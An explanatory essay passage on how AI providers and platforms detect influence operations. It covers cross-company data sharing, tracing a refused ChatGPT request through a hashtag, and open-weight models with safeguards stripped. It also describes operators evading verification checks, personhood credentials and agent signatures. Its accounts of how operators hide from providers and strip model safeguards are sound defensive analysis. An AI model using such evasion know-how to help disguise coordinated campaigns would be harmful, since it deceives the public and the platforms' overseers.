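| Model provider | Prompts, outputs, uploaded files, login and billing details | Where a customer published the output, and who reacted to it |
| Payment firm | Who paid whom, how much and when | What the payment was really for |
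| Outside researcher | Public posts on many sites, and some website registration details | Devices, payments and private messages |

### What appears when records are combined

The International Burke Institute, the fake think tank, had only a few hundred followers on Meta's services, but OpenAI had evidence linking it to larger channels on Telegram. One of the people in Russia who used ChatGPT to promote the institute also used it to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels, and kept asking for Russian summaries of what those channels had posted. The operation's channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Meta could not have learned about this Telegram activity from its own records, nor could OpenAI have learned what the operators paid for advertising on Facebook.

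Public material was a third source of evidence. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but even with all three sources, OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

Model providers also need one another's findings, because operators switch between models. In 2025 OpenAI read a public report by Anthropic on an influence operation and recognized an actor it had banned the year before. In another case, a tip from OpenAI about repeat misuse of its models led Anthropic to a person in Kenya who was having Claude write political tweets in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look spontaneous.

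Payment records would be most useful against bought reviews, where Amazon has the review and PayPal has a record of the refund. Comparing them would show a refund of the exact purchase price soon after each five-star review, which would be hard to explain innocently. But a marketplace with unrestricted access to payment records would learn a great deal about ordinary customers, so it would be safer to compare records only for sellers already under suspicion.

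### From a prompt to a public account

Providers can find an operation before it publishes anything, because its operators first ask the model for plans, personas and sample posts. Anthropic trains its automated systems to detect such requests. Its "visibility into these operations ends once it's live", so its investigators depend on public sources and other companies' data to learn what happened afterward.

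OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a search of this kind. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The status report included a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont" that the operators had launched.

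Investigators searched for the hashtag and found it on X, Pixiv (an art-sharing site) and Blogspot (a blogging service). It appeared from late October onward, next to memes that matched the themes in the report. The accounts' creation dates also clustered around late October. One X account that used the hashtag had attacked a Chinese dissident and a human rights group in January, which connected the new campaign to older ones.

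The hashtag was good evidence because hardly anyone else used it. If the report had quoted only a comment such as "I completely agree", a search would have returned posts by thousands of unrelated people.

OpenAI could not verify some of the user's claims. For example, the user wrote that operators had filed thousands of false complaints against a dissident named Hui Bo to get his X account restricted. OpenAI could confirm that X had restricted the account, but only X could check who had complained.

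A prompt is also weak evidence of what someone went on to do. One customer that Anthropic banned in June 2026 had invented more than 255 social media identities, but Anthropic did not conclude that anyone had used them. Prompts for propaganda can look much like prompts for ordinary marketing. The person in Kenya used the same procedure to advertise retail brands, so a filter for batches of casual-sounding tweets would flag many advertising staff.

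Operators can hide from a provider in several ways. Three Iranian state-aligned users reached Claude through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location, and verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers, but they revealed who they were by naming their institutions and roles in conversation. In another case, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so their activity would have appeared under an innocent customer's name.

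People also tell chatbots things they wouldn't publish, so scanning prompts intrudes on privacy more than scanning public posts. A provider looking for political manipulation may read a real activist's drafts. The provider can reduce the intrusion by letting staff read conversations only after automated systems have found several signs of misuse, but customers have to trust it to follow that rule.

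### Models that no provider can watch

These measures work only if the operator uses a model on the provider's computers. An open-weight model runs on the operator's own machine, so its developer receives no prompts, cannot refuse a request and has no account to ban. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the risks of releasing model weights irreversible and says that users can remove the safeguards relatively easily. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, says that misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the weights are open.

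Influence operations already use such models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* identified two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with safeguards removed, that a Russian network was probably using to write articles. The model has only eight billion parameters, so it can run on a well-equipped desktop. The ChatGPT user who planned the Takaichi campaign also claimed that teams in one Chinese province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

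OpenAI learned about those teams only because a user asked ChatGPT to edit the teams' status reports. If the user had edited them with a local model, OpenAI would not have seen them. Provider reports may therefore overrepresent operators who are careless or who want the best available writing.

If 40 percent of operations use only local models and providers catch half of the rest, providers catch 30 percent of all operations. If the local share rises to 80 percent, they catch 10 percent, even though they still catch half of the rest.

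The Singapore Consensus calls for research into tools that trace harmful models and their actions back to their origin. Such a tool might show that 300 accounts run on one version of Llama, but not that they have one operator, because anyone can download that version.

### Phone, document and payment checks

Even if nobody can monitor the model, a platform can make it harder to open many accounts. The usual checks each require something that most honest people have but an operator finds inconvenient to collect in bulk.

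| Check | What it stops | What it costs honest users | How operators get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code sent to a phone | Free registration by a simple script | Excludes people without a number of their own, and can link an account to a name | They rent numbers or buy verified accounts |
| A photo of an identity document, often with a selfie | Operators who cannot obtain or forge documents | Excludes people without documents, and exposes sensitive data | They use stolen documents or AI-generated images |
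| A card payment | Large numbers of very cheap accounts | Excludes people without a card or the money | They use virtual cards |

A phone check proves only that someone could read one message sent to one number. Porcelli (2026) argues in *Clear Human Web* that signals such as phone numbers cost an attacker no more than they cost an ordinary user. An operator can also pay someone else to pass the check. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the network run from France and Spain seems to have obtained some of its profiles from account farms, businesses that create accounts in bulk to sell.

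*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) cites an estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. The upper figure is almost 27 times the lower, and the price of an account can't be worked out from either.

At a hypothetical price of 20 cents per phone verification, an operator would pay $200 to verify 1,000 accounts. At $5 each, the cost would be $5,000. The network run from France and Spain spent about $21,400 on advertising, so it could have afforded either. The higher price would do more to deter a spammer who earns a few cents per account.

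Document checks are harder to pass but also concentrate sensitive information. Porcelli cites a study of US states that require websites to verify visitors' ages, which found that one provider serves more than 60 percent of the sites that do so. That provider often collects face photos and identity documents along with the name of the site the person wants to visit. Schroeder and colleagues write that millions of internet users have no identification, and that rules requiring real names endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

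### Proving there is one person without naming them

A personhood credential is digital proof that its holder is a real person, and it reveals nothing else about them. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person only one credential. They also require that nobody, including the issuer, be able to trace what the holder does with it or connect the holder's accounts on different services.

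A simplified version works like this:

1. An issuer, such as a tax office, checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials.
2. The applicant's phone stores the credential, which contains a secret number.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone combines the secret with the forum's name to produce a pseudonym.
4. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that it came from a valid credential, without revealing which one.
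5. The forum accepts the pseudonym if it is new. A second attempt by the same person produces the same pseudonym, so the forum can refuse it.

Another forum has a different name, so it receives a different pseudonym for the same person, and the two forums cannot find shared members by comparing their lists.

Someone who wanted 1,000 accounts on a forum would then need credentials from 1,000 people. Fewer people are needed if the forum accepts several issuers. If issuer *i* allows *k*ᵢ accounts per person, one person can open up to *k*₁ + *k*₂ + … accounts. With three issuers that each allow one account per person, 334 people are enough for 1,000 accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this so that no single issuer controls everyone's access.

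### What the European wallet can and cannot do

Each EU member state must offer its residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026, and Porcelli proposes building an anonymous proof of personhood on these wallets. A person's wallet shows one registered issuer that it holds a valid state identity, without sending the person's name or other details. The issuer signs a limited number of tokens, and the person's browser uses one each time it opens a session at a website.

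The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them. In simplified form, the browser picks two random numbers, *x* and *r*, and sends the issuer *x* × *r*ᵉ, where *e* is a public number. The issuer signs by raising what it receives to a secret power *d*, chosen to cancel *e*, which gives *x*ᵈ × *r*. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number.) The browser divides out *r* and keeps *x*ᵈ, which is a valid signature on *x*. If a website later shows the issuer that token, the issuer cannot tell whose it is.

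Current wallets do not limit each person to one account. The issuer counts tokens against a pseudonym that the wallet creates, but users can delete that pseudonym and create another to collect a new set of tokens. The European Commission's technical documents describe a stricter pseudonym as necessary in the long run, but no wallet offers it yet. The tokens also give a website a temporary session, not a lasting pseudonym, so the site cannot use them to recognize a person it has banned.

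The design protects the privacy of people's browsing better than it protects against abuse of power. A state that runs an issuer, or obtains its records, could learn who has collected tokens and how often, but the tokens would not reveal which sites those people visited. The state could also revoke someone's identity and stop them from getting more tokens. A dishonest issuer could sign unlimited tokens for machines, and every site that trusted the issuer would admit those machines until somebody removed it from the list of trusted issuers.

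### Rented, stolen and permanently banned

People can rent out a credential without giving it away. Idena, an earlier system, verified people through tests that everyone took at the same time. Porcelli notes that its users rented their keys to others who controlled many at once. If a service lets people use one credential to verify any number of accounts, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the account to an AI. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) concludes that a credential protects a system only as long as nobody can resell, share or automatically generate it.

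A limit still makes renting accounts expensive. If 1,000 people each charged $5 a month, the accounts would cost $60,000 a year. A government could pay that, but few sellers of kitchen goods could. Any of the 1,000 people might also talk to a journalist. The limit would not affect campaigns such as Dark Clark, whose employees were real people and could honestly have obtained their own credentials.

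Repeated checks would make renting harder. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) argues that checking a person once gives limited protection against fake accounts that last for years, and proposes short, timed tasks that a human has to keep completing. If each account needed one minute a day, 1,000 accounts would take almost 17 hours of human work every day. On a platform with 100 million genuine users, the checks would also take 1.7 million hours of those users' time every day. The proposal depends on tasks that AI cannot do, and these are becoming scarce. Porcelli cites a program that passes every challenge in one widely used version of reCAPTCHA with no more attempts than a person needs.

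Adler and colleagues count it as a benefit that a banned user could not return under a new name, but this would also apply to people banned by mistake. Today a wrongly banned activist can usually open another account. With one credential per person, she might lose access to the platform for good. False complaints like those the ChatGPT user described would then be more effective against dissidents. Platforms that adopt such credentials would therefore need better appeals than they have now, and a way to restore access when a credential is stolen.

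An optional credential would still exclude some people, though fewer than a mandatory one. World, a private company that scans people's irises, says it has verified about 18 million people, which is a small fraction of those online. A platform that ranked verified accounts higher would make unverified ones less visible. Dissidents might be the least willing to enroll, because they would have to trust the issuer's promise that it cannot trace them.

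### Signatures for declared agents

Many AI agents have no reason to pretend to be human. With Web Bot Auth, a standard in development, an agent signs its requests to a website with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public key in a directory to identify the agent's operator. A related proposal, authenticated delegation, extends the technology behind "log in with" buttons so that an agent can prove who authorized it and what it may do.

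A signature stops a stranger from passing off an agent as a well-known company's. It could also have helped the volunteer who mistook OpenAI's agents for spam, since signed edits would have shown whom to contact. Honest users lose little privacy if the key identifies only the company that runs the agent, but more if it identifies the person who sent the agent. A thief who copies the key can sign as its owner until the owner cancels it.

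These signatures do not help detect agents that pose as people, or show that two declared agents are independent. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost and register every copy, and that no current standard guarantees that agents can be counted as separate. It suggests tying registration to a deposit, a statement by the operator or a fingerprint of the model. But a deposit favors rich operators, and thousands of unrelated people who use the same model would share a fingerprint.

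A marketplace could instead combine the two systems and require each agent to carry an anonymous proof that it acts for a person. The marketplace could then count 40 recommendations from one person's agents as a single opinion. The agents of 40 different people could still coordinate, or favor the same kettle because they run on the same model.

### Who checks the companies?

Meta keeps a public GitHub repository of technical indicators and descriptions of behavior from the networks it removes. These records can be useful years later. When OpenAI investigated the campaign against Takaichi, it could compare that campaign's use of Blogspot and Pixiv with what Meta had reported in 2023 about Spamouflage, the Chinese propaganda campaign.

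Shared indicators have drawbacks. Operators can read them and abandon the listed domains. If one company lists a genuine website by mistake, the site may lose its audience on several platforms at once. Like Meta's reports, the lists cover only networks that someone has detected.

Porcelli cites Meta's estimate that about 10 percent of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and about 4 percent are false. Outsiders have no good way to check these figures. Schroeder and colleagues point out that platforms have a financial reason to be lenient, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They propose that platforms monitor continuously for unusual coordination and submit to public audits. Platforms that refuse would lose access to advertising markets or app stores.

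To measure what a company misses, an auditor would need a random sample of accounts the company had not flagged, or permission to plant test networks. Reviewing past removals would cover only accounts the company had already flagged. Schroeder and colleagues warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively. That danger is greater if the politicians who write the rules benefit from covert campaigns.

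The proposed AI Influence Observatory would spread the work among universities, nonprofits and international institutions. Members would agree on standards of evidence, combine limited data from companies with reports from journalists and whistleblowers, and publish verified incidents that regulators could act on. Approved researchers would analyze sensitive data in a controlled environment. An observatory could have combined the Telegram, ChatGPT and Facebook evidence on the Burke Institute without relying on each company to decide what to share.

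Companies comparing lists of users would have to choose the data carefully. They often scramble phone numbers first, so that they learn only which numbers match. But there are few enough phone numbers that someone could scramble them all and use the results to look up the originals. Adding a secret key prevents this, as long as whoever holds the key is trustworthy.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, such as threats to elections. Researchers apply for non-public data through a national regulator, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. A separate provision covers public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data and partly because anyone could buy its "verified"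 badge without a meaningful identity check.

This kind of access could give researchers data missing from Meta's published indicators, including accounts no platform has flagged and ordinary users for comparison. It is better suited to measuring how many campaigns a platform missed than to stopping one in the last week before a vote, because a regulator has to approve each request for private data. It does not cover a payment firm's records or prompts on an operator's own computer.
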